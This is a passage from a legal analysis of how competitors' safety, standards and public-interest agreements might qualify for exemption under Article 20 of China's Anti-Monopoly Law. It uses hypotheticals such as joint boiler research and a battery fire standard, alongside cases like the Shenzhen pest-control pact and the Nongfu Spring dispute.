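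Finally, the published cases are a poor sample of all agreements between competitors, because the agreements most likely to qualify for exemption may never become cases. If three wheelchair makers agree on a common battery connector, and users, hospitals and rival makers are all pleased with it, probably nobody will complain to SAMR or sue. An official who does look at the agreement may decide that it is fine before opening a formal investigation, which leaves no exemption decision to publish. A price cartel, by contrast, has customers with a reason to complain.

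For these reasons, the absence of successful claims is weak evidence that a well-documented safety agreement would fail. Stronger evidence would be a series of SAMR decisions rejecting serious research or standards agreements, but none is known. The Luqiao ruling supports only the narrower conclusion that a court will reject a plausible benefit if the firms do not prove it, and may then strike down the useful parts of the contract along with the rest.

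The known rulings also leave the technological improvement and public interest grounds untested. The Luqiao schools relied on efficiency and help for smaller firms, and the Beijing franchisor relied on ground 7. Developers who relied on the untested grounds would have to argue mainly from the text of the law and SAMR's rules.

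## The technological improvement ground

Ground 1 of Article 20 exempts agreements whose purpose is "to improve technology, research and develop new product", in the unofficial translation in Mayer Brown's *Anti-Monopoly Law of the People's Republic of China*. The natural reading is that either purpose is enough. Two windscreen makers would improve technology by making their existing glass harder to shatter, and would develop a new product by inventing a windscreen that clears its own ice.

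In *反垄断法“鼓励创新”的功能定位及其实现*, a study of innovation in the AML, Guo Chuankai (2023) argues that this wording is too narrow because it leaves out, for example, research on new equipment. Guo would reword ground 1 to cover innovation "in technology, products and other areas". The equipment example is debatable, because equipment is a product to the firm that sells it. New ways of organising work fit the current wording less easily, so two hospitals that agree on a better shift system would probably have to rely on ground 2, which covers efficiency.

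Li Jian and Hu Yin (2026) confirm in *反垄断法视角下“内卷式”竞争的治理*, an article on excessive competition, that ground 1 remains untested. The failed claims they describe relied on ground 5, which covers recessions, and mostly came from plain cartels. Joint research is common. Li and Hu point to established carmakers that develop electric cars with newer brands or battery companies, and note that few firms have all the knowledge, staff, money and equipment needed for a major innovation.

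Three makers of payment cipher devices, which authenticate payments, defended their agreement as innovative in a case that reached a Beijing appeal court in 2018. The court ignored this defence, according to Guo, who adds that courts and authorities often distrust claims that an agreement promotes innovation.

### What the official guidelines accept

The best official guidance on ground 1 is in two sets of guidelines that the State Council's Anti-Monopoly Commission issued in January 2019. The car industry guidelines state that agreements on research and development, specialisation, technical standards, joint production and joint purchasing usually increase efficiency and promote competition. They give the example of cooperation on electric and other new-energy vehicles, which lets firms share the investment risk. But such agreements are not automatically exempt.

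The guidelines on intellectual property cover any industry and are more specific about which added restrictions raise doubts:

| Form of cooperation | Expected benefit | Terms or effects that raise doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint research | Cheaper and more efficient research | Limits on members' research in unrelated fields; limits on further research once the project ends; control over members' unrelated inventions |
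| Cross-licensing (firms license their patents to each other) | Lower licensing costs and wider use of patents | Exclusive licences; barriers to outsiders; less competition in later stages of supply; higher product costs |
| Patent pools (firms license their patents jointly) | Lower transaction costs | Limits on members' own licensing or research; exchange of price and output information |

The authority weighs the factors in the last column, so none of them makes an agreement unlawful by itself. Li and Hu add that research agreements can harm competition if they include price coordination or exclusivity. They consider the risk lower than in an industry-wide agreement to cut capacity, because joint research usually involves only a few firms.

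Neither set of guidelines mentions pooled testing, but the intellectual property guidelines define joint research broadly, as jointly developing technologies or products and using the results. Testing prototypes on a shared rig should qualify as joint research if the firms use the results to improve their designs. The claim is weaker if they only test finished goods before sale, unless the results feed back into development.

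The same guidelines set five conditions that an agreement's benefits for innovation or efficiency must normally meet. Four resemble the facts a court requires under the 2024 Judicial Interpretation: a causal link, the least harm to competition, no severe restriction of competition, and a share of the benefits for consumers. The fifth is that the agreement must not seriously hinder innovation by other firms.

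The condition on least harm also addresses how hard firms must look for alternatives, because it compares the agreement only with other ways of promoting innovation that are within the firms' reasonable commercial choices. A court does not have to apply this standard to an exemption claim, but a defendant could cite it against the argument that some theoretical alternative always exists.

### Two joint laboratories

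Ground 1 is consistent with Article 17's ban on restricting new technology, since only agreements that the ban covers need an exemption. But the two provisions are awkward for firms whose agreement both promotes and restricts research.

Suppose five makers of gas boilers set up a joint laboratory to develop a burner that produces less carbon monoxide. Each pays a share of the budget and may use the results. Each may still develop burners alone or with other partners.

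This agreement does not limit anyone's research, so it probably falls outside the five named kinds of forbidden agreement. SAMR could still use the catch-all category if it had evidence of harm, for example if the firms used laboratory meetings to discuss prices. Without such harm, the laboratory may not need an exemption, and if it did, ground 1 would fit it well.

Suppose the agreement also requires the five firms to close their own burner projects for four years and forbids them to work on burners with anyone else. It then restricts the development of new technology, so the firms need an exemption.

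They have two reasonable arguments for the added terms. Combustion engineers may be so scarce that six separate projects would all be understaffed. A member with its own project might also send its weaker engineers to the laboratory and keep its best ideas for itself.

Milder terms could largely solve both problems. Each firm could promise the laboratory a fixed budget and named engineers, agree to share any relevant discoveries, and then use its remaining staff as it liked. Unless the firms can show that they would have no engineers to spare, the ban on rival projects looks unnecessary.

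The ban also removes the alternatives if the joint design fails. China's Ministry of Commerce raised a similar concern about the merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont in 2017. As Guo describes the decision, the ministry thought the merged firm might invest less in parallel research and release new products later. Guo objects that the ministry did not properly consider how hard it would be for each company to innovate alone, or whether they needed to develop products together. The boiler makers would need evidence on both points.

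For joint research, the factors listed in the intellectual property guidelines include restrictions on research in unrelated fields and on research after the project ends, but not this ban on rival research in the same field while the project is running. European rules draw a similar line. The European Commission's *Block Exemptions* describes regulations that exempt certain research agreements whose benefits outweigh their harms. Under the 2023 regulation on research agreements, firms lose this exemption if they restrict each other's research in unconnected fields, or in the same field after the joint work ends. They may agree not to run rival projects during the joint work, though competitors qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25%.

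The similarity may be deliberate, since an official explanation of the Chinese guidelines says they draw on established practice abroad. But China has no equivalent exemption for a temporary ban on rival research, so the boiler makers could not rely on the guidelines' silence and would have to prove their case under Article 20.

A short time limit would help. The car guidelines describe fixed resale prices for new-energy cars, for up to nine months after launch, as necessary to encourage dealers to promote the new product. That restriction is vertical, and nine months is much shorter than four years, but the example suggests that the authorities may tolerate a restriction that ends once it has served its purpose.

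### Restricting technology without fixing prices

A competition authority can impose large fines for an agreement that only limits technical development. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler on cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The carmakers had agreed on tank sizes and ranges for AdBlue, a liquid that neutralises nitrogen oxides, and so avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. It was the Commission's first cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development.

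The Commission had no concerns about parts of their cooperation, namely a standard filler neck for the tanks, discussions of AdBlue quality, and joint development of dosing software. These helped the technology work without limiting how well any firm could clean its exhaust.

The decision has no authority in China, and it concerned a limit on a beneficial technology. It does not settle how to treat firms that hold back a dangerous technology so that they can make it safer.

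### Can slowing one technology improve another?

Suppose the boiler makers are also developing a more powerful burner, which heats water faster but is more likely to leak carbon monoxide. They agree to stop work on it for two years and move the engineers to a sensor that shuts the boiler off when it detects a leak. To bring this agreement under ground 1, they would have to establish four premises:

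1. Making a technology safer improves it.
2. The firms made the agreement in order to make boilers safer.
3. Stopping work on the burner will produce a better sensor, or produce it sooner.
4. The sensor would not improve as much if each firm could continue its burner research.

On a narrow reading of ground 1, the first premise is false, because technology improves only when it leads to more products or better-performing ones, and a boiler with a sensor heats no more water than one without. Supporters of this reading could argue that, because Article 17 specifically protects the development of new technology, an exception for halting it should be narrow. They could add that ground 4 already covers public-interest aims, which might include preventing accidents.

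On a wide reading, safer technology is improved technology. This reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better. Most people would say that a more reliable brake improves a car, even if the car goes no faster. The statute also lists improving technology separately from developing new products, so an improvement need not result in a new product. Ground 4 does not exclude safety from ground 1, since one agreement can serve both purposes.

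Official texts give the wide reading some indirect support. The car guidelines list higher quality and technical upgrading as benefits to consumers, and the 2016 draft guidelines on exemptions also included greater safety, according to an article on Mondaq. Both passages concern the consumer condition rather than ground 1. The draft also apparently never took effect, since Li and Hu found no implementing rules for the exemption clause ten years later. Still, if greater safety is a benefit of better technology, it would be strange not to treat it as a technological improvement.

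The wide reading therefore seems more convincing, but it establishes only the first premise. The firms' purpose is a matter of evidence. Minutes about leak tests would support their account, while emails about the cost of competing on power would undermine it.

Causation is harder to prove. The burner will be just as dangerous after a two-year delay if nobody works on its safety, so the agreement needs to commit staff or money to the sensor. Those resources must also be useful for that work, and burner engineers may know little about sensors. The firms would have a better argument if the sensor had to match the burner's design and each new burner made the previous sensor obsolete, because stopping changes to the burner would then give the sensor team a fixed design to work on. A pause in AI training would face the same difficulty unless the developers could show how it helped their safety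 research.

On necessity, the firms could argue that any of them that stopped alone would risk losing customers. If one moves its engineers to the sensor, its rivals may launch the powerful burner first. This supports having an agreement, but not one that stops research. The firms could instead promise not to sell the new burner until it works with a sensor that passes an agreed leak test. That promise also restricts competition, since it can delay a product, but it leaves each firm free to develop the burner and rewards the first to solve the safety problem. To justify the broader ban, the firms would have to show that this option would not work, perhaps because the research itself was dangerous.

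Ground 2 does allow firms to give up one activity to do another better, by agreeing to specialise. In Li and Hu's example, two companies that both make products A and B agree that each will concentrate on one of them. Both products remain on the market, whereas the boiler makers would all stop developing the same burner. The comparison supports the boiler makers only if some firms continue developing the burner, or if the halt is short.

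The 2022 amendment also added encouraging innovation to the AML's purposes in Article 1. Guo argues that courts should therefore put gains from innovation ahead of short-term effects on prices and output. This would help firms whose research agreement raised prices for a while, but it would not resolve the boiler makers' case, because their agreement gives up one innovation for another. A court would have to compare a safer boiler with a more powerful one, and Guo's approach does not settle which should count for more.

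Under the intellectual property guidelines, the outcome may also depend on whether an agreement seriously hinders innovation by *other* firms. The boiler makers would therefore be in a better position if a sixth manufacturer could continue its burner research and license the sensor on fair terms. If they denied it the patents it needed, they would be restricting the research of a competitor that had never agreed to stop.

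## The unified standards ground

The boiler makers might find it easier to agree on a leak test that every new boiler must pass. They would then rely mainly on ground 2, which in the National People's Congress Standing Committee's text covers firms that improve quality, cut costs or raise efficiency by "unifying specifications and standards of products" or by specialising.

An agreement needs more than uniformity to qualify for exemption. Suppose the bakers in a town agree that every loaf will weigh 400 grams. If customers liked having a choice of sizes and the bakers save nothing, the agreement only ends competition on size. If a single size lets the bakers share cheaper tins and bake faster, they start to have a case for exemption.

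The English translation joins quality, cost and efficiency with "and", which could suggest that an agreement must improve all three. That would exclude most quality standards, since a better product often costs more to make. The Chinese text separates the three aims only with commas, so the more sensible reading is that improving one is enough.

The word "products" could also narrow ground 2. The AML elsewhere uses "commodities" for both goods and services, so a strict reader might say that ground 2 does not cover service standards, such as how often lift companies inspect cables. Firms that agree on a working method, such as a testing procedure, should therefore show how it improves what they sell.

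### Does safety count as quality?

The AML does not define quality, but in ordinary speech the word covers safety, so a ladder that collapses is a bad ladder even if it is light and cheap. Article 26 of China's Product Quality Law supports this reading, because its requirements for product quality include freedom from unreasonable danger to people and property.

The main textual argument against this reading comes from China's Standardization Law. Article 1 lists better product quality and the protection of health, life and property as separate aims, according to the translation in SESEC's *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017). (SESEC is a project that posts European standards experts to China.) But a statute's aims often overlap, and Article 22 of the same law includes safer products among the goals of standards.

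Safety therefore probably counts as quality, at least when it protects the people who use the product. It is less clear how far ground 2 covers danger to others, such as neighbours injured when a battery catches fire in a stairwell. The Product Quality Law protects people in general, but firms relying on ground 2 must also show that consumers share the benefits, which is easier when the buyer is the person at risk. For dangers that fall mainly on the public, firms would do better to rely on ground 4 as well.

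### Which standards need an exemption

The Standardization Law distinguishes standards mainly by who sets them:

| Kind of standard | Who sets it | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national | Central government | Everyone; firms may not make, sell or import products that fail it |
| Recommended national | The central standardization authority | Nobody, but the state encourages its use |
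| Industry | Central government departments | Nobody, as above |
| Local | Provincial and some city authorities | Nobody, as above |
| Group (or "association") | Associations, chambers of commerce, industry alliances and similar bodies | Members, if they agree to; others may use it voluntarily |
| Enterprise | One firm, or several together | Firms that declare that they follow it |

The current Standardization Law has been in force since 1 January 2018, as NPC Observer's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* records. Before that reform, the government held most of the power to set standards, according to SESEC's *Chinese Standards*.

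A firm that obeys a mandatory standard, or decides by itself to follow a recommended one, does not need an exemption because it has not agreed on anything with its rivals. Group standards are different because competitors often write them together, as they do with joint enterprise standards. Even these need an exemption only if they restrict competition. For example, a group standard for the size of hotel key cards hardly restricts competition if every member may ignore it.

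China's mandatory national standard limits electric bicycles to 25 km/h. If the manufacturers had privately agreed on the same limit, they would have given up competing on speed and would probably have needed an exemption.

An official request does not have the same effect as a mandatory standard. SAMR's 2024 compliance guidelines give the example of a city agency that tells eight local firms to work together, divide up sales territories and fix prices. Both the agency and the firms break the law. Companies can also break the law by adding a forbidden agreement to a lawful government standard, for instance by jointly refusing to supply shops that stock products that fail a recommended standard.

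The government also may not use industry standards to restrict competition, under revised rules in force since June 2024 (Xinhua, 2023).

The government route also affects whether the agreement is necessary, because companies and associations may propose a mandatory national standard. A court could ask why the firms did not do that instead of making their own agreement. They could answer that the danger was too urgent to wait or that the authorities had rejected their proposal, but they would need evidence.

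### Competition rules for private standards

A standard that restricts competition can presumably still qualify for exemption under ground 2, even though Article 22 of the Standardization Law prohibits using standards to restrict competition. Article 22 alone would leave ground 2 with almost nothing to exempt, but under Article 39 of the same law the authorities deal with breaches under the AML, which includes the exemption clause.

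The Standardization Law also requires associations to develop group standards openly, transparently and fairly. A draft national code from May 2026, which appears in English in SESEC's *Association Standardization* (2026), is more specific. Every willing member must be able to take part, and small firms, consumers and foreign-invested members must have equal standing. Outsiders may join as observers, advisers or drafters. The association may not charge for participation or favour the owners of existing technology. The draft's "GB/T" number marks it as a recommended standard, so breaking it would not by itself breach the AML, but following it would help firms show that they did not write their standard to keep anyone out.

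SAMR's 2023 rules on intellectual property deal with exclusion directly. Without a justification, competitors may not use standards to conclude agreements that:

- keep particular firms out of standard-setting, or reject their technical proposals;
- stop particular firms from using the standard; or
- commit the parties not to use a competing standard.

These rules apply only when firms are exercising intellectual property rights, such as patents. Firms that write a standard that involves no patents could still break the AML itself, for example by organising a boycott.

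Product safety is one reason that can justify such an agreement under the rules. Suppose a group of lock makers rejects a rival's design because it opens when hit with a hammer. They may have a justification, and if SAMR accepts it, they do not need an exemption under Article 20. They would want to keep the test results and show that they tested their own locks with the same force.

SAMR's November 2024 guidelines cover standard-essential patents, which are patents that any firm following a standard must use. In the National Law Review's translation, one sign of a monopoly agreement is that particular firms are prevented, without good reason, from carrying out tests or obtaining certification. An open standard is of little use to a newcomer if the only approved laboratory will not test its product.

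Access to patents matters for the same reason. Under the 2023 rules, a dominant firm may not conceal a patent while helping to write a standard and then demand payment from those who use it. It also may not charge unfairly high fees for an essential patent or refuse to license it without good reason.

Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2024* reports that the authorities had investigated more than 50 cases involving trade associations since the AML's adoption. SAMR's May 2023 draft guidelines for associations listed standards among the documents an association may not use to organise a monopoly agreement, and recommended checking them for antitrust problems before publication. The final guidelines followed in January 2024, according to Chambers' *China's Antitrust in 2024*.

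### Minimum standards and caps

A minimum standard sets a level that every product must reach but leaves firms free to do better, while a cap stops them from doing better. The Standardization Law is built around minimums. Private standards may not fall below the mandatory national ones, and the state encourages associations and firms to exceed the recommended ones.

Minimum standards are usually easier to defend under ground 2 because firms can still compete to exceed them. A cap on quality works against the ground's purpose and can restrict new technology, as the European carmakers' agreement on diesel exhaust did. The guidelines on standard-essential patents also treat limits on the quality or quantity of products as possible signs of a monopoly agreement.

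A standard written as a maximum can set a minimum level of safety. For example, a maximum surface temperature for toasters still lets any maker offer a cooler one. The electric-bicycle speed limit is harder to classify because it protects people by restricting something buyers want. Ground 2 might cover a private limit of this kind, but the firms would have to show that better brakes or some other safety measure would not be enough.

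Dates need the same care. An agreement that all products will meet a standard by 1 July lets any firm comply in March and advertise that it has, but an agreement that nobody will launch a new product before 1 July fixes the timing of competition. As with the boiler makers' new burner, a promise to sell only products that pass a test would be less restrictive than a ban on launching before a set date.

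A minimum standard can also exclude rivals or stop sales altogether. If only one patented part can pass the test, competitors without a licence have to leave the market. If no existing product can pass, the firms have agreed to stop selling. Limited testing capacity can have a similar effect, since a laboratory that tests only two products a month can delay a launch as effectively as an agreed launch date. Firms can reduce these problems by specifying the result a product must achieve rather than its design, and by checking that outsiders can realistically meet the standard.

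### A battery standard

Suppose six makers of electric-bicycle batteries adopt a group standard through their association. A battery must not catch fire when a nail pierces it, and from 1 July the members will stop selling batteries that fail. Each maker may choose its own design. Anyone may use the standard, and the testing laboratory charges members and non-members the same fee.

The promise to stop selling the old batteries limits output, so the makers need an exemption. Ground 2 fits well if safety counts as quality. They could support their case with fire records and with tests of the old and new batteries.

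Necessity is harder to show because the makers could instead label the batteries that pass and let buyers decide. They might reply that a label would not protect the neighbours, who do not choose the battery. Sales figures from a trial of the label would help their case, especially if most buyers still took the cheaper battery.

The makers would weaken their case if they added any of these terms:

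| Added term | Why it is harder to defend |
|---|---|
| No battery may have a range above 80 km | It caps performance, even for batteries that pass the test |
| Nobody may sell a battery that passes before 1 July | It fixes timing and keeps safer batteries off the market |
| Only members may use the laboratory | It shuts out rivals |
| Members may not use any other fire-safety standard | It blocks a rival standard, even a stricter one |

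The range cap has the best chance of the four. A larger battery stores more energy and may burn longer, so the makers could argue that the nail test does not cover the whole danger. But they could instead design a harder test for larger batteries, which would still let someone build a safe one.

### The bottled-water dispute in Beijing

A 2013 dispute shows how competitors or sellers might use a standard against one firm. According to Beijing Review (2013), *The Beijing Times* had reported that Nongfu Spring, which sold about a fifth of China's bottled water, followed a Zhejiang provincial standard that was lower than the national one. Beijing's association of bottled-water sellers then suggested withdrawing the brand from the city. SHINE's *Industry body seeking Beijing ban for Nongfu Spring water* reported that the association accused the company of violating national standards and described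 its own actions as protecting the local market.

Nongfu Spring answered that the Zhejiang standard was stricter. SHINE's *Nongfu Spring halts Beijing barrels* quotes its chairman, who pointed out that the standard had 57 criteria, compared with 28 in Fujian's and 37 in Hunan's. Critics said its limits for some chemical elements were too loose. Both claims could be true, since a standard can cover many substances and still allow too much of one. Firms that rely on ground 2 should compare the limits that matter for safety rather than count criteria.

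The association's notice does not seem to have led to an antitrust ruling. If the sellers had agreed to follow it, they would have been boycotting one producer. Ground 2 would have been an awkward defence, because they would have been punishing a firm over an existing standard instead of unifying standards.

They would also have struggled to prove that a boycott was necessary. Beijing's quality inspectors investigated the company and temporarily stopped its production in the city. Health officials were already reviewing four overlapping national standards and planned to issue a single one by the end of 2015. In the meantime, the association could have paid for tests of every brand, published the results, and let each shop decide what to sell.

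## The social public interest ground

The battery makers' best argument was that neighbours may lose their homes because of a battery they did not buy. Ground 4 suits this argument better than ground 2. It covers agreements that serve social public interests "such as" saving energy, protecting the environment and relieving disasters. The conditions on competition and consumers also apply to ground 4.

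### What "such as" covers

The Chinese text ends its list of examples with 等 (*deng*), which can mean "and so on" or mark the end of a complete list. Ground 4 could therefore be read narrowly, to cover only the listed interests and others very like them, or widely, to cover any public interest that the state recognises in its laws or official policy.

Nobody seems to have defended the narrow reading at length. The closest is the Mondaq article on the 2016 draft guidelines, which reduces ground 4 to saving energy and protecting the environment, apparently as shorthand. The narrow reading can still be defended on the grounds that firms are poor judges of the public interest when their profits depend on the answer, and that ground 7 already lets the legislature or the State Council add further cases.

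The wide reading has clearer supporters. Han, Yin and Lu (2021), in *Mission Impossible*, suggest that SAMR should treat environmental and social goals in general as forms of the public interest. Their examples of social goals include ending poverty, improving education and achieving gender equality. The law professor Hao Qian (2013), in *Trade Associations and Private Antitrust Litigation in China*, calls the provision "relatively open-ended".

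The text mostly favours them. Article 1 of the AML names the social public interest as one of the law's purposes and does not confine it to the environment or disasters. The examples in ground 4 also have little in common except that they benefit the public. They include saving energy, and the last one is "disaster relief or assistance to the indigent" in the translation in *SAMR Optimizes Antitrust Enforcement to Mitigate Pandemic* (2020), a briefing by the law firm Zhong Lun.

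The choice between the readings may matter less for public safety than it seems. On the strictest reading, firms would have to present a safety agreement as disaster relief, so they could cooperate to put out a warehouse fire but not to prevent one. The legislature seems unlikely to have wanted that. On the wide reading, firms need only show that the state treats the danger as a public concern, as it already does for dangerous products under the Product Quality Law. Agreements to prevent accidents therefore probably fall under ground 4, although no court or regulator seems to have decided the point.

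### The pest controllers of Shenzhen

Courts have considered ground 4 at least once, in a case about pest control. Members of a Shenzhen trade association signed a "self-discipline" pact not to charge less than 80% of the prices that the city's price bureau had published in 1997. A member who charged less could lose its certificate to provide the service. A customer sued the association, asking the court to invalidate the pact and award one yuan in damages.

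The Shenzhen court ruled against the customer. As Cheng describes the judgment, the court reasoned that pest controllers use toxic chemicals and that labour costs had risen a great deal since the bureau published its prices. It said that firms charging far less would have to use inferior products, which would endanger public health. The Guangdong High People's Court upheld the result in 2012.

Commentators disagree on whether this was an exemption. Han and colleagues report that the High Court found a prohibited price-fixing agreement and then exempted it in the public interest. According to Hao Qian, both courts found that the pact was not price fixing. The lower court cited ground 4 only as extra support, and the High Court did not base its analysis on the exemption clause.

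Hao Qian's version seems more likely. It fits Cheng's account, in which the High Court stressed that the members had only 22.31% of the market and that nobody had shown that prices rose or service got worse. It also fits Li and Hu's 2026 finding that no agreement had yet won an exemption under Article 20. The case shows that judges may take public health seriously, but it is weak authority for an exemption.

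Cheng also criticises the Shenzhen court's idea of a public benefit as far too broad, because it could justify price fixing for any product that affects health. For example, bakers could fix the price of bread by arguing that cheap loaves might contain mouldy flour.

The pest controllers would probably find an exemption harder to win today. Under the 2024 Judicial Interpretation, they would have to prove that the minimum price was necessary, but rules on pesticides and staff training would protect health more directly. After the Luqiao ruling, they would also need evidence of a real effect, such as records showing that the cheapest firms had used more dangerous chemicals.

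### The public's interest and the industry's

Firms in a price war often say that ending it would benefit everyone. In 2015 a court in Enshi, Hubei province, accepted this argument from a group of travel agencies that had agreed on prices, service standards and joint promotion. The court thought independent pricing would lead to "vicious competition". Cheng points out that the court did not require any wider social benefit, and hopes the case is an anomaly. The Luqiao schools complained of the same kind of competition, but the Supreme People's Court voided their agreement.

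Ground 4 should require a benefit to people outside the industry. One way to check is to set aside the firms' own profits and see whether any benefit remains. None does if the travel agencies' agreement only raised their margins. But if two rival bus companies agree to keep a night service running during a flood, stranded passengers get home even if neither company earns anything.

The importance of a service is not enough to justify an exemption either. Weak concrete can bring down a building, but Cheng reports that in 2014 a Nanjing court quickly rejected the argument that concrete needed a minimum price to ensure its quality.

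A fire-safety case from Hainan had a similar result. In 2017 a branch of the province's fire association got firms that test fire-safety equipment to agree on minimum prices. Each of the 21 firms eventually paid a deposit of RMB 30,000 and would lose RMB 20,000 of it if it undercut the others. The provincial fire service had earlier asked the price authority to set standard prices, but the authority replied that testing was a competitive trade and the market should set them. In November 2020 Hainan's market regulator fined the association RMB 400,000. Its decision does not mention an exemption claim, although fire testing protects lives at least as directly as pest control.

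The State Council's 2024 guidelines on trade associations direct them to strengthen self-discipline and maintain market order, but also forbid them from restricting competition in breach of the AML. An association therefore cannot treat "order" as permission to fix prices.

The government now wants to curb ruinous price wars, which it calls "involutionary" competition. Under the wide reading, firms could therefore argue that the state has recognised an end to price wars as a public interest. Li and Hu reject price fixing as a remedy because, although it would stop prices from falling, it would also protect firms that ought to close, and consumers would pay more while those firms stayed open.

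Industrial policy raises the same problem. On the widest reading of ground 4, any agreement that helped achieve a goal the state might want, such as larger carmakers or a domestic chip industry, could qualify. The structure of Article 20 suggests a narrower reading, because grounds 3, 5 and 6 deal with small firms, recessions and foreign trade respectively, and they would be largely redundant if ground 4 covered every economic goal.

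Wang (2023), in *Highlights and Issues Concerning the Amendment of China's Antimonopoly Law*, raises a related objection to adding "encouraging innovation" to the law's purposes. Wang fears that the addition leaves unclear which purpose has priority and invites industrial policies such as subsidies, most of which go to state-owned firms. Although this objection is not about ground 4, it applies even more strongly there, because "public interest" could mean any government priority.

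### Benefits for people who buy nothing

A public-interest agreement must also let consumers share its benefits, which is odd because the people who gain may not be consumers of the product. If a paper mill stops polluting a river, the main beneficiaries live downstream, and many of them may never buy its paper. Article 1 of the AML lists consumers' interests and the social public interest separately, so it is hard to argue that "consumers" means the public.

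In 2015 Shanghai's pricing bureau issued trial opinions, valid for two years, on price-related agreements between small and medium-sized firms in the city's free trade zone. According to CMS's summary, the opinions treated customers as benefiting if they got a lower price for the same quality, better quality at the same price, or more convenience. The opinions also allowed for "other relevant circumstances", but none of the benefits they named would reach a family living downstream.

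Han and colleagues argue that the consumer condition greatly reduces the chance of an exemption for environmental and social agreements. They propose either deleting that condition for such agreements or reading "consumers" to include business customers. They would also relax the condition on competition, so that an agreement could qualify unless it eliminated competition entirely.

Including business customers would help a printer that buys paper from the mill, but not the family downstream, who buy nothing from it. Only deleting the condition would solve that problem. But private firms could then make their customers pay for benefits that go to other people, a decision normally left to a government that can tax and spend. When the legislature amended the AML in 2022, it kept both conditions.

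Australia uses a different test. According to White & Case, its competition authority can protect a restrictive agreement from legal action if the agreement has a net public benefit. The authority has allowed industries to charge levies that pay for the recycling or safe disposal of batteries, tyres and paint.

Chinese firms have had little guidance on these exemptions. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC 2023) found little discussion of sustainability agreements in China, even though the AML expressly provides for exemptions. The government promised guidelines on exemptions in an action plan of January 2021 but had not issued them by 2026.

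*Sustainability Deficit in China's Competition Law* (2026) describes the "green exemption" as largely dormant. The AML has no clear standards for identifying an environmental agreement or measuring its benefits, and judges tend to prefer conventional competition analysis to weighing uncertain or distant benefits. The article proposes clearer standards, a role for environmental experts, consultation before an agreement starts, and monitoring afterwards.

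Han and colleagues also point out that environmental gains are hard to quantify in a particular case. Environmental experts could help with this, because an official can compare two prices fairly easily, but valuing cleaner water takes different skills.

The European Union has gone further, with the European Commission publishing guidelines on sustainability agreements in 2023, when only a handful of authorities had done so, according to JD Supra. Kloub, Carroll and Daïnesi Signoret (2023), in *Sustainability Agreements in the EU*, expect the authorities to judge most, if not all, genuine sustainability agreements by their effects. Those that restrict competition may still qualify for exemption under Article 101(3).

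In China, a promise to stop selling a polluting product limits output, so the firms have to go straight to Article 20.

### Retiring a polluting product

Suppose four companies make dishwasher tablets that contain phosphates, which feed the algae in a large lake. They agree to switch to phosphate-free tablets within a year. Each company can still choose its own recipe and price.

The purpose clearly falls under ground 4, which names environmental protection, but the companies must still prove that the agreement can achieve that purpose. If nearly all the phosphate in the lake comes from farms, changing the tablets will make little difference, and the companies would need measurements to show otherwise.

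The tablet makers would face the same questions about necessity as the battery makers, such as why they did not label the new tablets or ask the government to ban phosphates. They could answer that the old tablets clean better, so a company that switched alone would lose customers.

Whether the four companies meet the condition on competition depends largely on the market. It is easier to meet if other makers remain or can easily enter. It also helps that the four still compete on price and cleaning.

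The consumer condition is the hardest to meet. Buyers who live by the lake get cleaner water, but buyers three provinces away may get only cloudy glasses. The companies could limit the agreement to shops in the area that drains into the lake. A larger share of the people who gave up the old tablets would then benefit, and the agreement would restrict less competition.

The companies may also want to agree on which factories to close. Li and Hu discuss a similar agreement under ground 5, in which firms in an industry with long-term overcapacity agree to retire old plants. They distinguish capacity, the most a firm could produce, from output, the amount it produces. Such an agreement should remove only surplus capacity and leave the remaining firms free to decide their prices, output and sales areas.

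In a case that reached the Supreme People's Court, brickmakers rationalised their capacity but also allocated production quotas and fixed prices. In Li and Hu's view, the quotas and price-fixing made the agreement ineligible for exemption. The tablet makers would run the same risk if they set a price for the new tablets or divided up the customers of a closed factory.

### Sharing scarce supplies in an epidemic

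The International Competition Network's *Horizontal Cooperation and Crisis Cartels at times of COVID-19* (2022) describes a global shortage of hospital gowns, gloves, masks and respirators at the start of the pandemic. On 5 April 2020 SAMR announced that it would exempt certain cooperation agreements, including those for disaster relief and for research on vaccines and protective equipment. CMS's *Announcement of the State Administration for Market Regulation on Anti-Monopoly Law Enforcement* (2020) calls this a noteworthy change in enforcement.

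The legal test stayed the same, and Zhong Lun advised firms to record their purpose and limit the cooperation to what that purpose required. SAMR also promised faster and stricter enforcement against agreements that hindered epidemic control, including, as CMS notes, coordinated price increases, output limits and market division in masks and medicines.

Suppose five mask makers have enough filter fabric for only half their orders. They agree to pool the fabric for eight weeks, with each supplying certain hospitals. This divides the market, so they need an exemption even though they mean well.

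The companies' case under ground 4 is fairly strong. SAMR's announcement suggests that fighting an epidemic counts as disaster relief, and the agreement gets masks to hospitals that would otherwise have run out. The companies would have to show why a shared list of the hospitals' needs would not have been enough. They might have evidence that, in the first week, three of them delivered to the same large hospital while two small hospitals received nothing.

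The consumer condition is easier to meet here than in the tablet makers' case, because the patients and nurses who benefit use the masks. Although hospitals buy the masks, the agreement should satisfy even a definition of consumers limited to end users, because patients are the end users of hospital care.

The companies would weaken their case if they also agreed on a price, since that would not produce more fabric. They should stop dividing up the hospitals as soon as fabric is plentiful again, even if the eight weeks are not over.

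## No severe restriction of competition, and a share of the benefits for consumers

An agreement relying on grounds 1 to 5 must also not severely restrict competition and must give consumers a share of the benefits, but firms have little guidance on either condition. The AML, SAMR's Provisions and the 2024 Judicial Interpretation do not define "severely restrict", and the Provisions contain only one sentence on the consumers' share. Firms therefore have to rely on factors written for other questions, a draft that apparently never took effect, and foreign guidance.

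### How much restriction is severe

Some restrictions of competition must not count as severe. Firms need an exemption only if their agreement restricts competition, so if every restriction were severe, no agreement could qualify. A restriction can presumably also be severe without eliminating competition, because the AML's definition of a monopoly agreement distinguishes eliminating competition from restricting it.

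Before SAMR bans an agreement outside the five named kinds, it must consider a list of factors, such as market shares and effects on price, quality and entry. This list is the closest thing to a test of severity. SAMR uses it to decide whether an agreement restricts competition at all, but the same evidence can show by how much. The list doesn't set thresholds or rank the factors, so officials could agree on the facts and still disagree about severity.

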